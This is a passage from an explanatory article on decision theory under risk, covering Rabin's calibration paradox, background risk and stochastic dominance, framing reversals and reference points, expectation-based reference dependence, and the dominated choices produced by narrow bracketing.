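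The logic is sound, so the dispute is about whether anyone has these preferences. Wakker thought the assumption about prospect theory implausible, because with Tversky and Kahneman's numbers a person accepts the $75/$110 gamble once x reaches $175. Cox and Sadiraj had left open whether it was true. Bleichrodt and colleagues summarize some evidence for the $100/$110 gamble. In 2013 Cox, Sadiraj, Vogt and Dasgupta gave 41 German students a choice between a sure sum, ranging from €3,000 to €110,000, and an even chance of €100 less or €110 more, with a small chance of playing for real through a casino. A majority took the sure sum at all six levels tested. If individual students would do so throughout that range, and saw the sums as income, utility of income fails along with utility of wealth.

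Prospect theory passes this test because of its probability weights. With a weight of 0.42, the chance of ending €210 higher is worth only about €88, which does not make up for the €100 given up. But Sadiraj argues in *Probabilistic Risk Attitudes and Local Risk Aversion* that explaining caution about small stakes by distorted probabilities can require distortions so extreme that they too imply paradoxical choices.

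Andersen, Cox and colleagues (2016), in *Asset Integration and Attitudes to Risk*, pointed out that any of the assumptions behind Rabin's paradox could be the false one. The paradox assumes that a person maximizes expected utility, adds every prize to her wealth, and refuses the small bet over a wide range of wealth. Most of the evidence for the refusals came from different people with different levels of wealth, and nobody had followed one person through every level. Wakker answered that if most people who are somewhat richer than you refuse the bet, you would probably refuse it too if you were that much richer.

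Andersen and colleagues tested whether people add prizes to their wealth when choosing among lotteries. They combined Danish adults' lottery choices with confidential Statistics Denmark records of each person's wealth, and estimated how much of that wealth entered the choices. The estimate was less than 10 kroner for 77% of the subjects, and nobody behaved as if all their wealth counted. The result supports a utility of income, or something close to it. Bleichrodt and colleagues noted that it also fits a wealth curve with nearly constant absolute risk aversion, because wealth has almost no effect on choices under such a curve. But that curve faces Rabin's problem if the same people also refuse small favorable bets.

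### Other risks

The discussion so far has treated the small bet as a person's only risk, but people also own shares, fall ill and lose jobs, so their wealth is uncertain even without the bet. Mu, Pomatto and colleagues (2024), in *Background Risk and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion*, proved that if this background risk is large enough and independent of the bet, accepting an even chance of losing $10 or winning $11 stochastically dominates refusing it. Anyone who counts the background risk and respects dominance must accept, whether she uses a wealth curve, a value function with a kink or some other rule.

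This follows from how the bet changes her chance of reaching any given level of final wealth, say $50,000. Winning $11 lifts her over that level if she would otherwise have ended within the $11 just below it. Losing $10 drops her under it if she would otherwise have ended within the $10 just above. Winning and losing are equally likely, so the bet improves her chance of reaching $50,000 if the $11 band below holds more probability than the $10 band above. The lower band is 10% wider, so it can hold less probability only if the probability density of her wealth rises steeply around that point. If the density never rises too steeply anywhere, the bet improves her chance of reaching every level, which is what stochastic dominance requires.

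The permitted steepness depends on the bet. Mu and colleagues use a measure of riskiness R due to Aumann and Serrano, which for this bet is the positive solution of

½e^(−11/R) + ½e^(10/R) = 1.

The solution is R ≈ 110, so a person with constant absolute risk aversion of 1/110 is indifferent to the bet. The size S of the background risk is the reciprocal of the fastest proportional rate at which its density rises. Accepting the bet is dominant when R ≤ S, which here means that the density rises by at most about 0.9% per dollar. No weaker condition on S would guarantee dominance for every bet of that riskiness.

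The proof turns the background risk into the utility curve of an imaginary expected-utility maximizer. If G(a) is the probability that wealth ends at or below a, her utility from a is −G(−a). The bet is dominant exactly when she accepts it at every level of wealth. Her Arrow–Pratt index of risk aversion equals the proportional rate at which the density of the background risk rises. If this rate never exceeds 1/110, she is never more risk averse than the person with constant risk aversion who barely accepts the bet, so she also accepts it at every level of wealth.

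How much background risk this takes depends on the shape of its distribution. The table gives standard deviations large enough to make each bet dominant. The Laplace distribution has a sharp peak, the logistic is bell-shaped, and both have tails that shrink exponentially.

| Even chance to | Laplace | Logistic | Normal, with a floor on wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| lose $10 or win $11 | $156 | $200 | $3,318 |
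| lose $100 or win $110 | $1,557 | $1,997 | $10,498 |
| lose $500 or win $550 | $7,784 | $9,983 | $23,525 |
| lose $1,000 or win $1,100 | $15,568 | $19,967 | $33,361 |

The normal distribution needs separate treatment because its tails are too thin. Far enough to the left, its density rises faster than any fixed rate, so no normal risk meets the condition, whatever its size. The last column assumes average wealth of $100,000 and a floor at zero, such as bankruptcy protection, so the far left tail doesn't matter. Mu and colleagues compare these figures with a $100,000 investment in a fund that tracks the S&P 500. The investment's value has a standard deviation of about $1,000 over a day and $15,000 over a year. The risk over a year is large enough for Rabin's $100/$110 bet in all three columns.

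The theorem requires a floor or a background risk with no worst case. If the worst possible outcome is owning exactly $20,000, accepting the bet makes $19,990 possible, and a person who cares only about the worst case can refuse without violating dominance. Mu and colleagues considered it implausible that anyone would refuse a favorable small bet for that reason. Constant absolute risk aversion is not an exception to the theorem, even though a person who has it ignores independent background risk. When the background risk is large enough that accepting a bet she would otherwise refuse becomes dominant, her expected utility is minus infinity whether she accepts or not, so the theory gives no ranking that could contradict the theorem.

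The theorem also limits what the kink in the value function can explain. When a person's wealth is going to change by hundreds or thousands of dollars, an extra $10 rarely decides whether she gains or loses overall. Under Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 estimates, which include loss aversion, a person who combines the $10/$11 bet with her other risks accepts it once the standard deviation of those risks reaches $61 if they follow a Laplace distribution, $46 if logistic, or $43 if normal. The kink makes her refuse the small bet only if she considers it by itself.

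Someone with substantial background risk therefore cannot refuse small favorable bets while also respecting stochastic dominance and taking her other risks into account. Economists often observe such refusals, and few theorists want to give up dominance. Mu and colleagues conclude that people must be judging the bet in isolation, which is called narrow bracketing. They cite a survey of wealthy clients of a U.S. bank, with median wealth above $10 million, in which 71% refused a hypothetical even chance of losing $500 or winning $550. If the clients' other risks are as large as their fortunes suggest, no degree of risk aversion over total wealth can justify those refusals.

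## The reference point: framing reversals and expectations

A value function cannot rank options until someone decides which outcome counts as zero. Changing this reference point can reverse the ranking, as it did for the owners of $95,000 and $105,000 in the earlier example. Rewording a question can also change the reference point, which can lead one person to give opposite answers about the same final sums.

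### The same sums as gains or as losses

In 1979 Kahneman and Tversky asked 70 people to imagine that they had just received 1,000 Israeli pounds, about a third of a typical family's monthly income. They could then take another 500 for sure or an even chance of another 1,000, and 84% took the sure 500. Another 68 people imagined receiving 2,000 and then chose between losing 500 for sure and an even chance of losing 1,000. Of these, 69% gambled. Yet in both versions the safe option leaves a person 1,500 richer than at the start, and the gamble leaves her 1,000 or 2,000 richer with equal probability.

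A value function can produce both majority answers. The table applies the power function, with Tversky and Kahneman's median parameter estimates, to the same pair of options at four different reference points. Outcomes are weighted by their probabilities.

| Zero, as a sum above original wealth | Value of the sure 1,500 | Value of an even chance of 1,000 or 2,000 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 624 | 620 | sure 1,500 |
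| 1,000 | 237 | 218 | sure 1,500 |
| 1,500 | 0 | −148 | sure 1,500 |
| 2,000 | −534 | −491 | gamble |

The preference switches when the reference point passes about 1,830. The two groups' answers match the second and fourth rows, which suggests that most people counted the imaginary bonus as already theirs and ignored it because it came with both options.

Each participant answered only one version, so the experiment did not show any individual choosing inconsistently. But 84% took the safe option in the first version and 69% gambled in the second, so if the two groups were alike, at least 53% of people (84% + 69% − 100%) would make both choices.

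In the best-known framing reversal, from *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), Tversky and Kahneman told students that a disease was expected to kill 600 people. One group of 152 chose between a program that would save 200 people and a program with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. In this group, 72% chose to save 200 for certain. Another 155 students chose between a program under which 400 people would die and a program with a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would. Only 22% chose the first program, although it has the same outcome as saving 200 for certain. The first version sets the reference point at 600 deaths, so survivors count as gains, while the second sets it at no deaths, so deaths count as losses. Tversky and Kahneman found the same reversal among university faculty and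 physicians.

### Replications

These results have held up, though the effects are often smaller. In *Replicating Patterns of Prospect Theory for Decision Under Risk*, Ruggeri and colleagues (2020) put 17 of the 20 questions from the 1979 paper to 4,098 people in 19 countries, converting the sums to present-day local money. Kahneman and Tversky had based their argument on 13 comparisons between questions, including framing, and 12 of the 13 replicated. But 77% of the measured effects were smaller than the originals. Within individual countries, 247 of 304 possible effects were statistically significant in the original direction.

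The wording of the disease problem is flawed because the description of the certain program includes only the 200 people who will be saved, or only the 400 who will die, while the description of the risky program includes both the good and the bad outcome. DeKay and Dou (2024), in *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly From Mismatched Option Descriptions in Gains and Losses*, tested 81 variants on an online sample of 906 people and 521 students. Different combinations of complete and incomplete descriptions could amplify, remove or reverse the framing effect.

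Prospect theory cannot explain this unless the extra words change the reference point. Otherwise, "200 people will be saved" and "200 people will be saved and 400 will not" describe the same gain and should have the same value. In fuzzy-trace theory, an alternative explanation, people reduce the options to a gist, such as saving some people for certain against saving either some or none. Mentioning the 400 deaths removes that contrast.

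*Risky-Choice Framing Effects Persist When Option Descriptions are Matched and Complete* (DeKay, 2026) reports a replication with 1,697 people, in which some of the framing effect remained among the 477 who chose between options with matching, complete descriptions. The original gap of 50 percentage points is therefore a poor measure of the effect of changing the reference point alone. The objection about incomplete descriptions applies less to the 1979 money problem, because a sure gain of 500 has no second outcome to leave out.

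### Harvey's theorem on framing consistency

Harvey (1986), in *A Prescriptive Model for Averse-Prone Risk Attitudes*, showed that at any single wealth level a person can be risk-averse for gains and risk-seeking for losses without violating expected utility, although decision theorists often say otherwise. She can satisfy every axiom, including independence, with a utility curve that is concave above her present wealth and convex below it. This averse-prone attitude instead conflicts with a different principle, and the conflict arises when her wealth changes and the curve moves with it.

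Let c be a person's current wealth, x a change in wealth, and y = c + x their final wealth. Harvey defined the person's preferences as framing consistent if one ranking of gambles over y agrees with their rankings of gambles over x at every c. If two choices offer the same gambles over final wealth, the person must therefore choose the same way in both, even if their current wealth differs.

His Theorem 3 states that averse-prone attitudes at more than one wealth level are inconsistent with this condition. Suppose someone is averse-prone at both $95,000 and $105,000. Framing consistency gives her a single ranking of gambles over final wealth. That ranking must be risk-averse for all final sums above $95,000, because she is risk-averse for gains from there, and risk-seeking for all final sums below $105,000, because she is risk-seeking for losses from there. She must therefore prefer a sure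 $100,000 to an even chance of $97,000 or $103,000, and also prefer that gamble to the sure $100,000.

The argument uses only gambles whose outcomes all lie between the two wealth levels. If a person is averse-prone only for changes of up to $1,000, two wealth levels more than $2,000 apart produce no contradiction by this route, because the gains from the lower level do not overlap the losses from the higher one. Levels $1,500 apart still produce one. The contradiction is therefore hard to avoid for anyone whose wealth changes gradually and whose reference point moves with it.

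Harvey thought averse-prone choices were not necessarily mistakes. A manager may care whether her project ends in a gain or a loss, apart from the money. For her, reaching $100,000 from above is a different outcome from reaching it from below, and Harvey built a model for advising such people. He also asked when averse-prone choices reflect what people care about and when they come from limited experience or careless thinking. As evidence that experience matters, he cited Dickson's 1981 finding that professional risk managers were considerably more risk-averse about possible losses than other managers. Other researchers had found that people were much more cautious when a choice was presented as buying insurance than when the same choice was presented as a gamble. Harvey proposed telling people that their choices conflict with framing consistency and seeing whether they change them.

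### Which curves survive when zero moves

Theorem 3 excludes the averse-prone shape. A stronger question is which curves an analyst can use unchanged at every wealth level without producing a framing reversal. Suppose a person maximizes the expected value of one curve v, whatever her wealth. A fall of d in her starting wealth turns every change x into x + d if the final sums stay the same. Framing consistency therefore requires v(x) and v(x + d) to rank all gambles alike. Two curves do so under expected utility only if one is a rescaled and shifted copy of the other:

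v(x + d) = a(d)v(x) + b(d), with a(d) > 0.

This must hold for every x and d. Set v(0) = 0, which does not affect any choice. Putting x = 0 into the equation gives b(d) = v(d). Since x + d is the same as d + x, swapping the two must give the same result:

a(d)v(x) + v(d) = a(x)v(d) + v(x).

Rearranging gives (a(d) − 1)/v(d) = (a(x) − 1)/v(x) for any nonzero x and d. The left side depends only on d and the right side only on x, so both equal a constant k. Hence a(x) = 1 + kv(x), and there are two cases.

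- If k = 0, then a is always 1 and v(x + d) = v(x) + v(d). The only increasing curves with this property are straight lines through zero.
- If k is not 0, substituting the formula for a into the original equation gives a(x + d) = a(x)a(d). The only monotone solutions are exponentials, a(x) = e^(rx), so v(x) = (e^(rx) − 1)/k, where r and k have the same sign.

These are the linear and exponential curves of constant absolute risk aversion. The derivation doesn't require v to be smooth, and Harvey noted that v need not even be continuous. The same family of curves appears in his results on adding gambles together.

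The simplest reason the other curves fail is a kink at zero. If v has a kink at zero, then v(x + d) has one at x = −d, while a(d)v(x) + b(d) has one at x = 0, so the two expressions cannot be equal for all x when d ≠ 0. The power, logarithmic and two-piece exponential value functions described earlier all fail for this reason if losses weigh more than gains.

Tversky and Kahneman remarked in 1981 that framing would not matter if the value function and the probability weights were both linear. An exponential value function would also keep rankings from depending on the choice of zero. With a curve of any other shape, an analyst must either let it change with wealth, so that v(x) at wealth c is u(c + x) − u(c) for a fixed utility of wealth u, or accept that some rankings will depend on where zero lies.

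### Expectations as the reference point

Dependence on a reference point is less damaging if a theory can predict where that point will be. Kahneman and Tversky never specified how people form their reference points, and Masatlioglu and Raymond (2016), in *A Behavioral Analysis of Stochastic Reference Dependence*, point out that this makes general predictions and tests difficult. Different assumptions about the reference point have led to conflicting predictions. If it is present wealth, people should gamble to avoid a likely loss. If it is past wealth, investors should hold on to losing shares in the hope of breaking even. If it is the certainty equivalent of the gamble a person has chosen, she should dislike any risk, since some outcomes will always disappoint her.

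In *Reference-Dependent Risk Attitudes* (2007), Kőszegi and Rabin tried to unite these predictions by defining the reference point as what a person recently expected. An employee who expected a salary of $50,000 counts $40,000 as a loss, whatever she earned before. O'Donoghue and Sprenger's *Reference-Dependent Preferences* (2018) surveys applications of this idea to labor supply, job search, auctions and contracts.

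The model has two parts. A person gets ordinary consumption utility m(w) from wealth w, and gain-loss utility from comparing m(w) with the consumption utility of her reference wealth r:

u(w | r) = m(w) + μ(m(w) − m(r)).

For stakes of a few hundred dollars, consumption utility m(w) is nearly linear, so it can be measured in dollars. In the simplest version, a gain of x adds ηx and a loss of x subtracts ηλx, where η is the weight on gain-loss utility and λ is the loss coefficient. A person who was unsure what to expect compares each outcome with every outcome she thought possible and averages the results. Someone who expected an even chance of $0 or $100 and receives $50 therefore feels a gain relative to $0 and a loss relative to $100. The model leaves out probability weighting.

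Kőszegi and Rabin illustrate the theory with a person who faces a 50% chance of having to pay $100 and can insure against it for $55. The table gives the calculation for η = 1 and λ = 2.25, with all amounts measured from her present wealth.

| What she expected | Utility of insuring | Utility of taking the risk | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| to pay nothing | −178.8 | −162.5 | takes the risk |
| to pay $55 for insurance | −55.0 | −73.1 | insures |
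| to face the risk | −94.4 | −81.3 | takes the risk |

In the second row, taking the risk costs her $50 on average. She also has an even chance of ending $55 better off than she expected, which adds 27.5, and an even chance of ending $45 worse off, which subtracts ½ × 2.25 × 45 = 50.6. Paying the $55 premium doesn't feel like a loss because she expected to pay it.

This leaves open what she will expect. Kőszegi and Rabin assume that she predicts her own behavior correctly, so she can only expect to do something that she will in fact want to do. They call such a plan an unacclimating personal equilibrium. At a premium of $55, both plans qualify, because she insures if she expects to insure and takes the risk if she expects to take it. A preferred personal equilibrium is the qualifying plan that gives her the highest utility when she expects it and carries it out. Here it is insurance, which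 gives her a utility of −55, compared with −81.3 for taking the risk.

Both concepts apply when she decides shortly before the outcome, too late for her expectations to change. If she commits long in advance, her expectations have time to adjust to her choice. She then evaluates each option with that option as the reference point, and the best one is her choice-acclimating personal equilibrium.

The timing matters if the premium is $70. If she can commit to insurance in advance, she does, because that gives her −70, which is better than −81.3. If she has to decide at the last minute, she would not follow through on a plan to insure, because having expected to pay $70, she would get −70 from insuring and −48.8 from taking the risk. Knowing this, she expects to take the risk and does, which leaves her worse off than if she had been able to commit.

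Expectations also give a partial answer to the framing problem. In the 1979 money question, a person who has not had time to get used to the bonus still expects her old wealth, so her reference point is the same in both versions and she should make the same choice. If she received the bonus long ago, her reference point will have moved to 1,000 above her old wealth in one version and 2,000 above it in the other, and a reversal is possible. On this theory, two descriptions of the same sums should produce different choices only if people had different expectations. Most people in the 1979 experiment reversed after merely imagining the bonus, so their reference point must have moved for some other reason, perhaps because the wording led them to treat the money as theirs.

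### When a free chance of money is unwelcome

The choice-acclimating version has a defect that a utility of wealth never has. Suppose someone is offered a free ticket with a 1% chance of winning $100, and the draw is far enough away that she will have come to expect whatever she chose. With η = 1 and λ = 2.25, the ticket's value has three parts.

- The money is worth 1% × $100 = 1 on average.
- With a probability of 1% she wins, and she compares the $100 with the 99% chance of nothing that she expected. This adds 0.01 × 0.99 × 100 = 0.99.
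- With a probability of 99% she wins nothing, and she compares this with the 1% chance of $100. This subtracts 2.25 × 0.99 × 0.01 × 100 = 2.23.

The total is −0.24. She refuses the ticket, and she would pay up to 24 cents to be rid of it, although it cannot lose her any money. Not owning a ticket is stochastically dominated, but she prefers it because she avoids a likely disappointment. In general, a chance p of winning g is worth

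pg[1 − (1 − p)η(λ − 1)].

With these parameters, she refuses any free chance of a prize if the probability of winning is below 20%. For a $100 prize, a 10% chance has the lowest utility, −1.25.

Kőszegi and Rabin recognized this implication and gave reasons to take it seriously. They cited Frederick and Loewenstein's example of a prisoner who might be worse off with a small chance of release, because it makes staying in prison harder to bear. They also cited an experiment in which Gneezy, List and Wu found that people valued a risky option below its worst possible outcome. The failure doesn't arise in the other two equilibria, because if her expectations are already fixed when the ticket arrives, it can only improve her results.

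Masatlioglu and Raymond showed that, with η = 1 and linear gain-loss utility, the choice-acclimating version respects dominance if and only if λ lies between 0 and 2. The upper limit follows from the formula for the ticket. When p is close to zero, the bracket is close to 1 − η(λ − 1), which is negative if η(λ − 1) > 1, or λ > 2 when η = 1.

Typical estimates of loss aversion lie between 1.3 and 2, but they can't be compared directly with the limit of 2 on λ, because λ has a different meaning in this model. Someone who expected to keep her present wealth loses 1 + ηλ in utility for each dollar lost, counting both the dollar and the disappointment, and gains 1 + η for each dollar won. An experimenter who offered her unexpected bets would therefore measure a coefficient of (1 + ηλ)/(1 + η). When η = 1, this is only 1.63 for λ = 2.25, and 1.5 at the limit of λ = 2. If the model is right and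 η is 1, many people with ordinary loss aversion would therefore refuse a free chance of a prize. If the measured coefficient is 2 or more, the model predicts such refusals for any η.

Replacing the straight lines with curves that flatten out, as diminishing sensitivity requires, reduces the problem for large prizes but makes it worse for tiny ones. With square-root gain-loss utility, η = 1 and λ = 2.25, a person would refuse the free 1% chance only if the prize were below about $1.53. But a square-root curve is infinitely steep at zero, so a person with any λ above 1 would refuse the chance if the prize were small enough. Masatlioglu and Raymond proved that with such a curve, λ = 1, meaning no loss aversion, is the only value consistent with dominance.

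When λ is between 1 and 2, the choice-acclimating model has no dominance problem, but it also turns out to be a familiar theory under another name. Masatlioglu and Raymond showed that it makes the same choices as a model with no reference point in which the person replaces a chance z of doing at least a certain amount well by the weight

w(z) = (2 − λ)z + (λ − 1)z².

At λ = 1.5, an even chance of the better of two prizes gets a weight of 0.375 instead of 0.5, so loss aversion about expectations is equivalent to pessimism about probabilities. This equivalence makes the model easier to test, but the existing evidence on probability weighting doesn't favor it. The formula underweights small chances of a large prize, while people usually overweight them. At λ = 2.25, a 1% chance gets a negative weight, about −0.24%, which is why the model predicts that people refuse the ticket described earlier.

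Because of this equivalence, a version of Rabin's calibration argument also applies to the model. Suppose a person becomes less risk averse as she gets richer and, whatever gamble she already holds over a wide range of wealth, refuses to add an even chance of losing $100 or winning $110. She must then refuse a gamble in which she wins almost $100,000 with a probability of 99.46% and loses $20,000 otherwise. Kőszegi and Rabin's curved version can avoid this result, but with enough curvature near zero it violates dominance for small prizes.

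### Evidence on where people put zero

Kőszegi and Rabin drew on several findings that are not well explained by a reference point set at current wealth. On the television game show *Deal or No Deal*, contestants hold a suitcase with an unknown prize and receive offers to sell it. Post and colleagues found that contestants turned down better offers after a few rounds of bad news, which is consistent with them still comparing the offers with what they had hoped to win.

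Insurance is another example. In Sydnor's data on American homeowners, a policy with a $500 deductible cost about $100 a year more than one with a $1,000 deductible. The homeowners had about a 5% chance of making a claim, so the extra cover was worth at most $25 a year on average, yet most chose it. Typical versions of prospect theory that set the reference point at present wealth predict that they would choose the $1,000 deductible. One possible explanation is that people expect to pay the premium, so it doesn't feel like a loss, but the uninsured part of a claim does. Or they may overestimate their risk or follow an agent's advice.

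Experiments can control expectations more directly. In *Reference Points and Effort Provision* (2011), Abeler, Falk and colleagues paid students for counting zeros in tables of digits. Each student knew in advance that they had an even chance of receiving a fixed sum, €3 for some and €7 for others, instead of the money they earned. The €7 group worked longer, as the theory predicts, although the size of the fixed sum did not change what another table would earn.

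Exchange experiments have given conflicting results. Ericson and Fuster, in *Expectations as Endowments* (2011), gave students a mug and told them how likely they were to get the chance to swap it. Those told a swap was unlikely were more reluctant to make one. But Heffetz and List, in *Is the Endowment Effect an Expectations Effect?* (2014), manipulated expectations in a similar way and found little sign that expectations alone made a difference.

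*Searching for the Reference Point* (2020), by Baillon, Bleichrodt and Spinu, compared several possible reference points in one experiment, with payoffs of up to a week's salary. The most common were the status quo and a security level, the best result a person can guarantee herself. The study found little support for expectations as a reference point.

The choice between these two common reference points affects framing consistency. A zero set at the status quo moves whenever people come to see a bonus as theirs, so it allows the 1979 reversal. A security level depends only on the final sums on offer. In the 1979 question it is 1,500 in both versions, and a person who used it as her zero would take the safe option both times. But her ranking of two options could then depend on what else was available. Adding a sure 2,000 would move her zero to 2,000, where the first table in this section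 puts the gamble above the sure 1,500. Her ranking of those two options would reverse, though this would cost her nothing because she would take the 2,000.

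## Separate gambles that add up to a worse total

A value function can produce contradictions even with a fixed reference point, when a person faces several choices at once and makes each one separately. For their 1981 paper on framing, Tversky and Kahneman asked 150 students at Stanford University and the University of British Columbia to read two decisions together and then choose one option in each.

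| Decision | Sure option | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Gain | win $240 (84% chose this) | 25% chance of winning $1,000, otherwise nothing (16%) |
| Loss | lose $750 (13%) | 75% chance of losing $1,000, otherwise nothing (87%) |

73% of the students took the sure gain and the risky loss. Together these give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The pair they turned down, the risky gain and the sure loss, gives a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is $10 better in both cases. When Tversky and Kahneman described the two combinations as single gambles, every respondent chose the better one.

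The students ended up with the worse total because they treated the same risk differently in the two decisions. The risky loss is the risky gain with $1,000 subtracted from both outcomes. In the gain decision, they gave up $10 of expected value to avoid the risk. In the loss decision, they accepted it with no increase in expected value, since the gamble and the sure loss both had an expected loss of $750. Either pair of choices combines one gamble with one sure amount, so giving up the $10 did not reduce their total risk.

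The value function predicts this pattern. With Tversky and Kahneman's median exponent of 0.88 and no probability weighting, the risky gain has a certainty equivalent of $207 and a risk premium of $43. The risky loss has a certainty equivalent of −$721 and a risk premium of −$29. With the median probability weights from 1992, the risky gain is worth $246, so the person would gamble rather than take $240. But the risk premiums would then be $4 and −$162, which are even farther apart, so an experimenter who adjusted the sure amounts could make her lose much more than $10.

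### Why a changing risk premium is enough

Rabin and Weizsäcker (2009), in *Narrow Bracketing and Dominated Choices*, proved that the problem can arise without risk seeking or prospect theory. Their result covers a narrow bracketer, who applies the same preferences to each choice separately. She prefers more money to less, can rank any two gambles and has a certainty equivalent for each. By their Proposition 1, if adding the same sum to every outcome of a gamble changes her risk premium by more than δ, there is a pair of independent choices in which she picks a combination that pays at least δ less, at every percentile, than another she could have picked.

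The person described earlier who weighs each dollar lost as heavily as two dollars won shows why. She has no diminishing sensitivity, so she is never risk seeking.

1. An even chance of winning or losing $100 is worth ½ × 100 − ½ × 200 = −50 to her. A sure loss of $25 is equally bad, so her risk premium is $25.
2. Adding $100 to both outcomes gives an even chance of $200 or nothing. No loss is possible, so she values this gamble at its average of $100, and her risk premium is zero.
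3. Offer her a sure loss of $20 in place of the first gamble. She takes the sure loss, because it is better than −$25.
4. Offer her a sure $95 in place of the second gamble. She keeps the gamble, because it is worth $100 to her.
5. Her total is now an even chance of winning $180 or losing $20. If she had made the opposite choices, she would have had an even chance of winning $195 or losing $5.

She paid $20 to get rid of a risk in one choice when she could have got rid of an identical risk for $5 in the other. Her $15 loss is the $25 difference between the risk premiums, minus $10 because each of the two offers differed from her certainty equivalent by $5. Offers closer to her certainty equivalents would bring the loss arbitrarily close to $25.

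The general proof has the same steps. The experimenter offers slightly more than the certainty equivalent of the gamble with the higher risk premium and slightly less than the certainty equivalent of the other. The proof does not assume expected utility, so it also applies to people who weight probabilities.

This problem arises even with Bernoulli's logarithmic curve. The $5,000 bet had a risk premium of about $125 at a wealth of $100,000, but the premium rises to about $251 if the bet comes with a loss of $50,000. Someone who judged each choice against her present wealth, ignoring the result of the other, could lose up to about $125 with nothing in return.

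### The size of the loss, and people who partly add up

Rabin and Weizsäcker's Proposition 2 shows how much a narrow bracketer can lose if she maximizes the expected value of a smooth, increasing curve v. Of all the curves of constant absolute risk aversion, including the straight line, one stays closest to v over a given range of outcomes. K is the largest horizontal gap, in dollars, between that curve and v. Some pair of choices, with all payoffs inside that range, costs her an amount as close to K as one likes.

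The proof starts from the fact that the closest exponential curve must miss v by K at four or more points, alternately to the left and to the right. If it did so at fewer than four alternating points, bending or sliding it would improve the fit. Because the misses alternate, v is more cautious than the exponential curve about some gambles and less cautious about others. The exponential curve's risk premiums stay the same when the same amount is added to every outcome of a gamble, so those of v must change. For most commonly used curves, such as the power function, K grows without limit as the range widens. Rabin and Weizsäcker added that people are probably less likely to bracket narrowly when the stakes are very large.

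It might seem that a person who pays some attention to her total would be safe. Proposition 3 rules this out. Suppose she maximizes

U = α × E[u(total)] + (1 − α) × the sum of E[u(x)] over the separate choices,

where E stands for the expected value and α is the weight on the total. If u is smooth and does not have constant absolute risk aversion, then for any α below 1 there is a pair of choices that leads her to a dominated total. Each of them is between a sure sum and an even-chance gamble.

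The loss-averse person above is an example, although her curve has a kink. Suppose she gives 90% of the weight to her total and 10% to each choice on its own. She can either lose $4 for sure or take an even chance of winning or losing $100. She can also either take a sure $299 or an even chance of $200 or $400. Every possible total is a gain, so the part of her utility based on the total is risk neutral and favors the first gamble by 0.9 × 4 = 3.6. The part based on the first choice alone values the sure loss at −8 and the gamble at −50, so it favors the sure loss by 0.1 × 42 = 4.2. She therefore pays the $4. In the second choice, both parts favor the gamble, which is worth $1 more on average. She ends up with an even chance of $196 or $396, but taking the first gamble and the sure $299 would have given her an even chance of $199 or $399.

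A larger α makes such mistakes smaller but doesn't eliminate them. In this example, she would pay at most about $4.50 to avoid the first gamble, compared with $25 if she ignored the total.

### Why constant absolute risk aversion escapes

If a person has constant absolute risk aversion, shifting a gamble never changes its risk premium, so the two sure offers cannot exploit any difference. There is also a more direct explanation. For an exponential curve and two independent gambles X and Y,

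E[e^(−a(X + Y))] = E[e^(−aX)] × E[e^(−aY)].

The certainty equivalent of the sum is therefore the sum of the two certainty equivalents, so she gets the best total by choosing the best option in each decision separately.

So an observer cannot tell from her choices whether she brackets narrowly. *Narrow Bracketing in Effort Choices* extends this point beyond money gambles. It proves that how a person brackets cannot be identified from her choices if and only if her preferences are additive, meaning that the utility of two bundles together is the sum of their separate utilities.

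This exception requires the gambles to be independent. When they are correlated, the expectation of the product no longer splits into two factors, and a narrow bracketer who is not risk neutral can be worse off whatever happens, as with the opposite bets on one coin toss described earlier.

People may also add up some of their choices and not others. An employee might consider her salary and bonus together but her investments separately. Ke and Zhang (2026), in *Decision Making Under Multidimensional Risk*, model such a person as grouping her sources of income into brackets, finding the certainty equivalent of the total in each bracket and adding up the results. They proved that if the sources can be correlated in any way, her choices always respect stochastic dominance only if they match those of someone with a single bracket. If the sources are independent, she can have several brackets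 and still respect dominance, but only if she applies the same curve of constant absolute risk aversion to all of them.

Merging brackets still helps. With the coarsest grouping that fits her choices, Ke and Zhang's person respects dominance among any set of sources within one bracket, but violates it for some gambles over any set that spans two. If her absolute risk aversion decreases as her gains grow, as it does with the power value function, she also prefers to receive a given distribution of total gains from one source rather than from several independent ones. When she judges each source alone, its gains are smaller, and she is more risk averse over smaller gains.

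### How often people choose the dominated pair

Rabin and Weizsäcker ran two experiments to find out how common these choices are. For the laboratory experiment, they recruited 190 people, mostly students, at University College London. Each participant saw only one version of the 1981 problem. In the small-stakes versions, the choices were between a sure £2.40 and a 25% chance of £10, and between a sure loss of £7.50 and a 75% chance of losing £10. The day before, the researchers emailed participants that they would receive £22 for attending and might gain or lose money relative to that sum. They hoped participants would already think of the £22 as their own, so that losses would feel real.

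The researchers analyzed survey answers from 1,130 members of a representative panel of American households. All the choices were hypothetical, with outcomes ranging from a loss of $1,550 to a gain of $2,500. The researchers asked respondents to answer as if they would receive all their outcomes, and told them that the gambles were independent. The survey included the 1981 problem and three new pairs of choices. The table shows how many people chose the dominated pair when they made the two choices separately, and how many did so when shown the four possible totals.

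| Choices | Dominated pair, separate choices | Dominated pair, totals shown |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory: 1981 problem, up to £10, paid | 28% | 0% |
| Laboratory: same stakes, not paid | 34% | not tested |
| Laboratory: stakes 100 times larger, not paid | 54% | not tested |
| Survey: 1981 problem in dollars | 66% | 6% |
| Survey: nothing, or −$500/+$600; and −$500, or −$1,000/nothing | 50% | 29% |
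| Survey: $1,500, or $1,000/$2,100; and −$500, or −$1,000/nothing | 50% | not tested |
| Survey: $850, or $100/$1,600; and −$650, or −$1,550/+$100 | 40% | 3% |

*In the last three rows, each gamble is an even chance of the two amounts shown.*

Paying people for small stakes made no significant difference, but raising the hypothetical stakes from £10 to £1,000 increased the share who chose the dominated pair from 34% to 54%. In 1981 Tversky and Kahneman had found 60% with small real stakes, about twice the London rate. The London participants were less cautious about gains, with about half taking the gamble over the sure £2.40. The rate of dominated pairs therefore depends on risk attitudes as well as bracketing, since someone who brackets narrowly but likes to gamble on gains will avoid the dominated pair.

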